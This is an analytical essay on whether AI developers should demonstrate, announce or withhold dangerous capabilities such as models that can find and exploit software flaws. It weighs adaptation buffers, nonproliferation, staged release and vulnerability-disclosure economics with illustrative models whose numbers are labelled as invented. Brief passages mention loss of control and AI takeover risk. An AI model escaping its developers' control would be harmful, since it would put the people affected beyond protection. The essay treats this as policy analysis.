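# Demonstrating or withholding dangerous AI capabilities: which helps society adapt?

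## The two strategies and the choices between them

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release and sometimes find that a model can do something dangerous. Suppose a company learns that its new model can break into widely used software, such as web browsers and the operating systems that run most of the world's servers. The company must decide whom to tell and whom to let use the model. Saying nothing gives the people who maintain that software no reason to hurry to fix it, but if the company publishes everything, criminals and hostile governments learn as much as the defenders do, and some of them will act before the defenders can.

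Developers and their critics have argued over whether to demonstrate or withhold dangerous capabilities since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back its text-writing model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. One side holds that people and institutions adapt only to what they can see and use. It favours either releasing a capability outright or demonstrating it, which means showing publicly that it exists, with or without giving access. The other side favours withholding, which means keeping a model, method or finding from general access, temporarily or indefinitely. It argues that delay gives defenders more time.

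Much of the argument uses terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an outsider could abuse, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is a correction that removes it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that a vulnerability is only a potential weakness until somebody builds an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. An N-day is one they know about but that many users have not yet patched. N-days stay dangerous because a patch protects users only once they install it, and the time between a correction becoming visible and users installing it is called the patch gap. Researchers who find a flaw usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report it privately to those who can fix it and publish after a fix or a deadline. Carlini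 and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, set their deadline at 90 days plus a further 45.

### The range of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts AI systems into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. For a dangerous capability, the closed end of this scale needs finer divisions, because a developer that gives nobody access can still tell nobody, a few people or everyone about the capability.

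| Option | What outsiders know | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Nothing | Its own staff | Everything, barring leaks and theft |
| Private warning | Governments or affected firms know of the danger | Its own staff | The model, but not the warning |
| Public announcement without access | Everyone has the developer's word for it | Its own staff | The model, but not the news |
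| Demonstration | Everyone can see some evidence | Its own staff, unless it adds access | The model, but not the evidence |
| Restricted access | Usually that the capability exists | Vetted users, mostly defenders | Access, but not what users have already found |
| Staged release | That the capability exists, and more at each step | Wider groups, or larger versions, step by step | The steps still to come |
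| Hosted release with safeguards | What any user can discover | Anyone with an account, on the developer's servers | Access, in whole or in part |
| Open weights | What anyone can discover by taking the model apart | Anyone with the hardware | Nothing |

A developer cannot take back information it has disclosed, but it can restrict access to a model that runs on its own machines. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists what a company can do if risk rises after launch: block more requests, cut quotas, make users verify their identity again, move them to a lower tier or remove their access. None of this works with open weights, the model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers cannot recall such models, that users can remove the safeguards more easily, and that misuse is harder to trace.

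The options in the middle of the table are less secure than they look. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman the weights leaked after 12 days. A developer that lets vetted people download a model relies on every one of them not to leak it, and Meta's language model Llama leaked a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request.

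Uncertainty seems to favour starting near the top of the table, because a developer can open up later but can't recall published weights or a disclosed finding. Time lost by waiting can't be recovered either. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give defenders a head start, warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers get similar tools by theft, by their own development or from open models just behind the best ones, while defenders who obey the rules go without. It proposes three settings for access to AI with hacking skills. "Promote Access" spreads low-risk capabilities as widely as possible, "Manage Access" vets users for riskier ones, and "Deny by Default" admits a select few, in the extreme case only the developer and governments. Defenders can benefit even under the strictest setting. In one of the study's schemes, the model's owner gives hardly anyone access and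 instead runs simulated attacks for organisations that want to find their own weak points.

People who are allowed to use a model may also be unable to. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes a model's availability from access to it, which depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness for the task. OpenAI acknowledges in its plan that most small hospitals, school districts and water utilities lack the staff to run such models, and proposes to reach them through security firms and other intermediaries. Skilled attackers may therefore be able to use an openly released model well before the weakest defenders can.

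### Announcing and releasing are separate decisions

A developer can disclose a capability without releasing it, though public argument often treats secrecy and release as the only options. In April 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and gave the model only to selected defenders. That August, before the release of its model Astra, OpenAI similarly announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level at which a model can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets given only a general goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also slowed the model's development until it had suitable safeguards.

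The public has to take a company's word for an announcement of this kind. Developers can offer partial evidence, but they choose it themselves. Solaiman gives the example of image generators that their makers kept closed and showed off with hand-picked pictures of animals and human silhouettes, which revealed little about the systems' general capabilities or biases. Carlini and colleagues used a stronger method. For flaws that nobody had yet patched, they published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once the document is published, anyone can check that the two match. The hash proves that the researchers had that exact text when they published the hash, but not that the text describes a real flaw, which outsiders can judge only later.

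Developers also do the opposite, releasing a capability without announcing it, mostly by accident. Solaiman observes that users keep discovering new uses and misuses of generative systems after release. A developer can therefore release a dangerous capability it never noticed. A developer can also choose two points on the range at once. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026 with safeguards against hacking. At the same time, it released Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

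### What adaptation means

Both sides of the dispute appeal to adaptation, so the word needs a definition that favours neither. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. The paper describes five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something risky with it, a first harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Blocking either of the first two steps changes the capability or who has it, whereas adaptation takes the capability and its spread as fixed and acts on the last three. The paper compares this to climate policy, where building flood defences is a separate task from cutting emissions.

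Each of the last three links has its own kind of measure. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or costlier, defence stops the use from causing the first harm, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Bernardi and colleagues apply this to election manipulation. The harmful use is producing synthetic media, such as a faked recording of a candidate, perhaps tailored to individual voters. The first harm is that voters form false beliefs about the election. The wider damage is a result that doesn't reflect the voters' will, or a public that no longer trusts results.

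A government can work on avoidance here by making election interference a crime, and social media platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Defence includes public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI-made content, and provenance records that track a photograph from the camera through every edit. Remedy means impartial investigation and, in extreme cases, a second vote; Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all rerun elections. A clumsy awareness campaign could increase the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. If people come to believe that they cannot tell fakes from genuine recordings, a politician caught on tape can claim the tape is fake.

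To adapt, a society has to repeat three steps: identify and assess the risks, find and assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has since raised societal resilience to one of four main areas of AI safety research, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control after deployment.

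The release options supply this cycle with different information. Secrecy withholds test results from the first step, while a private warning or a demonstration would provide them. Restricted access and staged release add information about how people use a model. Information about actual incidents arrives only after something has gone wrong. People can begin adapting before any of this information exists, however. Bernardi and colleagues report that DARPA and ARPA-H, American government agencies for defence and health research, funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding vulnerabilities. Knowledge also doesn't guarantee action. Decades passed between wide understanding of the damage smoking causes and measures to reduce it.

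On this definition, withholding is never adaptation, because it limits how widely a capability spreads without changing the harm done at a given level of spread. Let D(t) be how widely the capability has spread by time t, and h(t) the harm it does per unit of spread. Total harm is roughly the sum of D(t) × h(t) over time. Withholding keeps D low for a while. Society is permanently better off if h falls in the meantime, for example because engineers patch software or banks change their procedures; otherwise the harm is only delayed. Advocates of the two strategies disagree largely about what makes h fall.

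### Two claims that evidence could count against

The exposure claim is that h falls mainly because people see or use a capability, so demonstration and release bring adaptation forward. OpenAI has argued for it longest and most fully. In the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained why it wanted to release successively stronger systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adjust the economy and pass regulation. It also argued that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so planning without experience is very difficult, and many small releases are safer than a single one that has to go right.

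OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, calls the policy "iterative deployment" and ties it to the premise that AI progress is continuous. If so, people learn from each system how to handle the next, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." If progress instead came in one leap, it would make sense to practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how the company now describes its handling of GPT-2. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, promptly accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 and argued that the new account tilted it towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). His objection about the burden of proof would stand even if progress were continuous.

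OpenAI's case also depends on speed. In its essay on AGI, the company says it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) describes a possible future in which AI develops and spreads so fast that society cannot adapt "in the 'normal way'". The company sells access to its models, so the exposure claim suits its business. That doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

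The delay claim is that defenders' work lowers h, and that they can do much of this work before the capability spreads. Carlini and colleagues make this claim about software. They expect language models to favour defenders in the long run, as earlier automated bug-finding tools did, but think attackers could gain in the short run if developers release carelessly. Limited release is meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models become widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it is generally available.

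A company can draw on both strategies, as OpenAI did in 2026. In April it argued against confining hacking-capable models to a handful of partners, because "Attackers will not wait", and proposed giving them to trusted defenders at every level. In August its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the company had released its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders that year, and that open-weight models were just a few months behind. In September its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop deployment of any system it could not sufficiently safeguard.

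The two claims can both be true, and developers who announce a capability while withholding the model are betting that they are. Both can also be false, if institutions neither respond to warnings nor use the time they get. The exposure claim would be weaker if defenders made repairs after a private warning, without a public demonstration, or if demonstrations changed nothing or taught attackers more than defenders. The delay claim would be weaker if rivals matched withheld models before anyone could finish the repairs, or if defenders had months and did not use them. Bernardi complained in *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* that the debate between release and restriction was largely ideological, "without a strong empirical case either way". Evidence is available, but each kind answers only part of the question.

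Withholding a capability gives defenders time to prepare only until the capability spreads to other models. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. Such figures don't measure whether defenders use that time. Studies of vulnerability disclosure provide better evidence on this question, because the records include dates for publication, patch and attack, and statisticians can compare flaws that researchers published early with flaws they kept quiet. Their findings apply only partly to AI, because nothing removes a model's general skill at finding flaws the way a patch removes a single flaw.

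Experiments that warn some people about manipulation and leave others unwarned can establish cause and effect, which the other methods rarely can. But they measure individuals, mostly over short periods, and their results mean little unless they separate discernment, the ability to tell true from false, from a general habit of doubting everything. Records of how quickly legislatures, banks or schools responded cover the institutions that such experiments miss, but nobody can rerun the same years with the capability kept secret. Case reports share that weakness and are also biased by which cases come to light. For example, a developer that quietly warned the right people, and saw them fix the problem in time, may have left no public record, while one that announces what it withholds does leave one.

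## Theory: how much time withholding buys

Whether a developer should try to withhold a dangerous capability permanently or only for a while depends on how its cost changes after someone first reaches it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner says that the cost of training the world's best model keeps rising, but once one model has reached a given level, matching that level gets cheaper very quickly. According to Toner, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

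She therefore separates two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time. For example, a government can track how fast companies are approaching AGI by watching the few largest and most expensive projects each year. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of skill, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage. That level stays dangerous however far the best models move beyond it, and more people can afford it every year. Misuse by terrorists and criminals is a fixed-capability problem.

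Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. AI does develop this way, unlike nuclear weapons, so Toner expects any attempt to deny a capability indefinitely to fail and to lead to a lot of surveillance.

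Some supporters of open models conclude from this that nobody should try. Toner objects that the danger remains. She proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a foreseen capability spreads, to prepare. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security, or plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. They could prepare for biological threats by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. Much of this work needs no AI. Toner offers these ideas as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

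### Lengthening the buffer, and where it fails

Toner would lengthen the buffer by making it end later and start earlier. To make it end later, she supports limited delay, the usual practice in which developers keep their newest models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years afterwards. To make it start earlier, she favours forecasting through uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, so that defenders know sooner what to prepare for. OpenAI had already written, when describing its research tool Deep Research, that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun and that governments should start on the countermeasures.

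Forecasting and delay therefore need each other, since defenders can't use extra time that they don't know they have.

Toner acknowledges that the buffer may not always be long enough. If AI advances so fast that several new kinds of attack arrive within a few years, together with economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting. Even a single threat could leave defenders with almost no buffer, for example if somebody discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

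Toner also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have often adapted to the misuse of more powerful tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work if humans lost control of such a system. Harm could also come sooner, because an uncontrolled system could cause it from inside the company that built it, before anyone else had a copy.

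### The case for keeping capabilities scarce

Toner was answering *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues for keeping AI that could cause a catastrophe away from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper calls this nonproliferation, after the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its rule depends on whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, which is known as the offence–defence balance. Under this rule, technologies that favour defenders should spread widely. Those that favour attackers should not spread widely if they could cause catastrophic harm, and are open to debate if they do only local damage.

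They place AI that can engineer viruses or hack infrastructure in the catastrophic class because repair in both fields is slow. The Chrome browser gets frequent updates, but a power or water company may run software whose maker went out of business, or machines it can't stop long enough to update. Such systems can stay unpatched for years or decades. An engineered virus would copy itself while researchers were still looking for a treatment, and many existing viruses have no cure.

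Hendrycks and his co-authors propose tracking advanced AI chips much as states track enriched uranium, protecting model weights and research ideas from theft, and requiring safeguards on the models themselves. They aim to stop weaker groups, and concede that security good enough to keep out a superpower's spies is implausible, because it could take years and American companies would lose many of their researchers.

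They can answer Toner's point about falling costs by noting that chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that a state can count. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power behind a model and its performance. Toner agrees that chip controls could limit who builds clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but such controls can't stop somebody from running eight chips in a basement, which may be enough to reproduce a capability once it is a few years old.

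A stronger argument for withholding is that repairs can be slow. If a water company needs ten years to replace its control system, six months' notice will hardly help, and keeping the number of capable attackers small for as long as possible is worth major sacrifices. But the company still isn't safe, because the capability keeps getting cheaper, and it must replace the system before withholding stops working.

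### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation more thoroughly than Toner does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like earlier ones and argue that the main defences against misuse belong at the points attackers target. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information showing whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Restricting the models would also take useful tools from defenders. Google, for example, has added language models to its automated testing for flaws in open-source software.

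Their second objection is that nonproliferation depends on one barrier. If somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and by then policymakers may have neglected other defences. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the public is at most a few months behind the best models. To maintain the barrier, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and then the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan call such a measure extraordinary when it addresses harms that nobody has yet shown, burdens companies other than those at fault, or bypasses the normal legislative process.

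Kapoor and Narayanan support this with the history of computer security. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been free to download for years, and defenders have come to rely on them. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed building in a way for officials to read private messages. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds could bring down leading commercial websites when internet worms first appeared, and think it plausible that government action would have reduced the damage.

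Kapoor and Narayanan themselves raise the most serious difficulty for the resilience case. Resilience depends on action by legislatures, agencies, hospitals and schools, and they describe the American record as underwhelming. A restriction requires action only from the executive branch and a few companies. If those other institutions won't build resilience, relaxing the restrictions leaves people with neither protection. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that the same government would have to run an increasingly demanding system of controls for decades. They prefer to repair ordinary policymaking, which would help with other technologies too.

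The three positions are closer on short delays than they sound. Toner favours them, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Toner has also found that many people who publicly argue for nonproliferation want it only as a temporary measure. In her experience, they worry at least as much about an AI takeover as about hackers and bioterrorists, but think the latter sound more respectable. The three positions do differ over the risk of a takeover. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

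### A model of the timing

Simple arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to examine. Let B be the length of the buffer in months, from the date defenders know of a danger to the date uncontrolled copies exist. Let a be the delay before anyone acts on the knowledge, and r the share of the necessary repairs that defenders complete each month after that. The protection P in place when the capability spreads is then

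P = r × (B − a),

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. All the figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the quantities interact.

| Invented case | Buffer (B) | Delay before action (a) | Repair per month (r) | Protection (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer withholds the model and warns defenders | 6 months | 2 months | 10% | 40% |
| Public demonstration also speeds up rivals | 4 months | 1 month | 10% | 30% |
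| Same demonstration, and repair speeds up too | 4 months | 1 month | 15% | 45% |
| Demonstration that does not help rivals | 6 months | 1 month | 10% | 50% |
| Withholding where repair is very slow | 6 months | 2 months | 1% | 4% |

In the second case, the demonstration persuades people to start a month sooner, but rivals catch up two months sooner, so defenders have three months to work instead of four and protection falls from 40% to 30%. If the pace of repair stays the same, a demonstration helps only when it removes more months from the delay than from the buffer. A faster pace can reverse the result. In three months, defenders exceed the original 40% if they repair more than 13.3% a month, and at 15% they reach 45%.

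So the choice depends on whether a demonstration would mainly speed up defenders or rivals. If a private warning would reach people who are ready to act, publicity can shorten the delay only a little, and any help it gives rivals is likely to outweigh that gain. If nobody would act within six months, withholding achieves nothing, and a demonstration that gets some of the work done is worthwhile even if it shortens the buffer by two months. Similarly, a forecast that comes two months earlier adds nothing if defenders find it less convincing and wait two months longer to act.

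In the last case, at a repair rate of 1% a month, defenders would need a buffer of 42 months to reach the 40% that they reach in six months with faster repair. In the dispute over nonproliferation, Hendrycks and his co-authors can cite this as a reason to withhold the capability for much longer, while Toner can reply that it may run on a home computer by then. Faster repair helps defenders under either view.

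If AI progress doubles in speed, defenders can lose more than half of their working time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. If every developer doubled its speed, rivals that now need six months to catch up would need three. If the delay before anyone acts stayed at two months, defenders would have one working month instead of four, and protection would fall from 40% to 10%. If only the leading company sped up, its rivals would fall further behind and the buffer for each capability might grow, but defenders would have more new dangers to deal with at once.

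The model leaves out that repairs continue after a capability spreads and that some repairs matter far more than others. Protecting 40% of targets can also reduce harm by less than 40%, because attackers can turn to the targets that remain. Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that defenders have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs to find only one they overlooked.

### When one developer's restraint changes anything

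Withholding a model lengthens the buffer only if it delays the first uncontrolled copies. Those copies appear when the developer publishes its model, a thief takes it, or a rival builds and releases an equivalent, whichever happens first. The developer decides only when to release its own model. If an independent competitor publishes an equally capable model in March, a company that withholds its own until June gives defenders no extra time beyond March.

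Rivals are rarely that independent. Some train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, which requires access to that model. Others follow published methods and save the time they would have spent on failed experiments. A rival may also need only proof that something is possible before it commits money and staff to it. In that case, an announcement gives away the most useful fact, and withholding the model afterwards recovers little of the lost time.

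In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this dependence to answer the objection that an American slowdown would let China win. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. The argument is about all the American companies slowing down. If only one did, Chinese companies could still copy its American competitors' models, which are usually almost as good. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

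One company can also change what its rivals choose to do. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and says that other companies adopt Anthropic's safety practices when job candidates name them as a reason for joining Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's competition for the lead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Both effects are plausible, but neither writer measures them. An agreement between developers would be more dependable than one company's example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that all developers promise not to train past common limits until they can better understand and monitor their models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea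 but consider it weaker than other ways of slowing development, partly because companies could game the measurements.

### Delaying training, release and internal use

Amodei's essay, published on 30 November 2026, announced several kinds of restraint. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It mainly wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company might extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory, and that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work.

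The pause on release was a separate matter, though Nolan's headline combines the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests. The company had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

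Of these measures, the pause on release comes closest to Toner's limited delay. Thieves may still steal the model and staff may still use it, but criminals can't buy access to it and rivals can't distil it. Delaying training goes further, since a model that hasn't been trained can't leak. Delaying internal use slows the work on later models and gives the company time to look for dangerous behaviour before relying on the new one. It doesn't keep an existing model from outsiders, so it guards against loss of control more than against misuse.

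Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Amodei called the same delay "very substantial", but he was comparing it with the few months that separate American companies. A six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over its competitors while hardly changing when anybody first builds something dangerous.

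The group estimates that waiting periods for internal use achieve more. If developers observed the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is nearly as good. They ran the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent confirmation. Amodei had earlier written that an extra year or two could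 greatly reduce the danger, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these proposals would not provide that much time.

These estimates concern when a capability first arrives. Delaying that date gives defenders more time to prepare for a danger they already foresee, but the buffer grows only as far as the date of spread is delayed too. The six weeks of delayed training could also lengthen the buffer if Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal. If theft would otherwise be the first way for the next model to escape, the buffer for that model could grow by far more than six weeks. Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is doing this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of their training anyway.

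## Theory: who gains when a danger is made public

The value of the time gained by withholding information about a danger depends on who would have used that information. If criminals already know what the developer is hiding, withholding it mostly keeps defenders uninformed. If they don't, publishing it may teach them. Computer security specialists argued about this long before AI models could hack, starting from two contradictory slogans, "there is no security through obscurity" from programmers and "loose lips sink ships" from the Second World War.

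### When secrecy protects

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tried to establish when disclosure improves security and when secrecy does. He rates a disclosure as high or low on how much it helps attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and on how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them to the problem. The two ratings produce four cases.

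| Effect of disclosure | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps defenders a lot | Open source | Information sharing |
| Helps defenders little | Public domain | Military |

Programmers who publish their code believe they are in the open-source case, because they expect attackers to find the flaws anyway and strangers to suggest repairs. An army that published a map of its minefield would be in the military case, because the enemy would learn where to walk and hardly any reader could improve the minefield. A model that is good at hacking fits the information-sharing case, because it would help both attackers and defenders a great deal. The aim in that case is to reach defenders without reaching attackers, which developers attempt by restricting access to vetted users.

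Secrecy also becomes less effective with use. A hidden defence may surprise attackers once, but they learn from each attempt. Swire uses the letter L for how much they learn, according to *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), notes on his draft from the security blog Shostack + Friends. Soldiers lose lives each time they test a fortified base, while hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with almost no losses, so its makers can't expect to hide much from them for long.

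By this reasoning, a flaw in a web browser is hard to keep secret, because anyone can keep searching the browser's code and better models make the search easier. An unreleased model's capabilities are easier to keep secret, because outsiders can't test the model. Once the developer puts it online, though, attackers can test its safeguards repeatedly and with little effort, as they can with a firewall.

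Swire concludes that secrecy works best where defenders can reliably identify one another and a chain of command can order repairs. Disclosure helps more where there are many users, no way to tell only the friendly ones, and nobody who can order them to act. A model that can hack involves both kinds of defender. Its developer can vet and brief a few dozen large software companies, but it cannot do the same for every clinic and town council that runs their products. This favours coordinated disclosure, with the software companies told first.

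Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's paradox treats disclosure as all or nothing, though advocates of disclosure never proposed publishing every detail. Swire had also written that there is no necessary difference between computer and physical security. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied that you know whether somebody stole your chair today but may not know whether somebody hacked you. If so, a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that attackers don't know about a flaw.

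Companies also keep secrets to protect themselves from competitors, a motive that Swire's follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats separately from security. In AI the two motives are hard to tell apart. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Slowing rivals may give defenders more time, but it also benefits Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction.

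### Why repair needs a deadline

Swire's model largely leaves out whether defenders will act on what they learn. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a software maker that knows about a flaw and decides when to release the patch. A public body, such as the American coordination centre CERT/CC, decides how long to keep the flaw secret.

In simplified form, let τ be the date of the patch and T the date on which the public body discloses the flaw. C(τ) is the maker's cost of producing the patch, which falls as τ gets later because hurried work is expensive. L(τ, T) is what users lose to attackers, which grows as τ gets later and grows faster once the flaw is public. The maker bears only a share λ of those losses, for example through lost sales, so it chooses τ to minimise

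C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

whereas society as a whole would be best off with the lowest value of C(τ) + L(τ, T). Because λ is less than 1, the maker patches too late. It stops waiting when another week would save it no more than its own share of the extra damage, and it ignores the rest.

A disclosure deadline can lead a maker to patch a flaw sooner, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in week τ, delaying the patch another week saves the maker 12 − τ thousand dollars. Until the patch, users lose $8,000 a week while the flaw is secret and $24,000 a week once it is public, and the maker bears a quarter of these losses. With no deadline, the maker waits until week 10, when the saving has fallen to $2,000, its share of the weekly loss. Disclosure raises that share to $6,000, so the maker waits past week 6 only if the flaw is still secret.

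| Flaw becomes public | Patch arrives | Users' losses | Extra cost of patching before week 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Week 10 | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Week 8 | Week 8 | $64,000 | $6,000 | $70,000 |
| Week 6 | Week 6 | $48,000 | $16,000 | $64,000 |
| Week 4 | Week 6 | $80,000 | $16,000 | $96,000 |
| At once | Week 6 | $144,000 | $16,000 | $160,000 |

A six-week deadline works best here. The threat of disclosure gets the maker to patch in time, so the flaw never becomes public without a patch. Shorter deadlines expose users without producing the patch any sooner. Arora and his co-authors reach the same general result, that makers usually patch later than is best for society and that a public body can hurry them by shortening the period of secrecy. Researchers have since tested this on real patch records.

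The same logic suggests that a developer withholding a hacking-capable model should say when it expects to release it, so that software makers have a date to work towards. But a deadline only motivates software makers who would suffer from missing it and are able to meet it. The volunteers who maintain much free software earn nothing from it, so λ is low for them, and if one model finds thousands of flaws at once, they can't fix them all in the time that was enough for a handful. Some weaknesses have no affordable repair. In *Random Developer's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter Random Developer (2025) points out that coordinated disclosure makes sense only if somebody can fix the problem. Otherwise, publication just tells more people how to exploit it.

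Whether disclosure helps also depends on how hard flaws are to find. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* models a game between software makers, their users and a hacker, in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw it corrects. Disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can easily search for unknown flaws. When searching is hard, the update may reveal a flaw that would otherwise have stayed hidden, harming users who don't install it. AI models make searching easier, which strengthens the case for disclosing and repairing individual flaws but doesn't by itself justify releasing those models.

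### Why AI may differ from software

Much of the early debate about publishing AI research used terms from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and critics of the delay also argued by analogy to computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that the analogy holds. They ask what makes published research more useful to attackers or to defenders, leaving aside its other benefits, such as economic growth.

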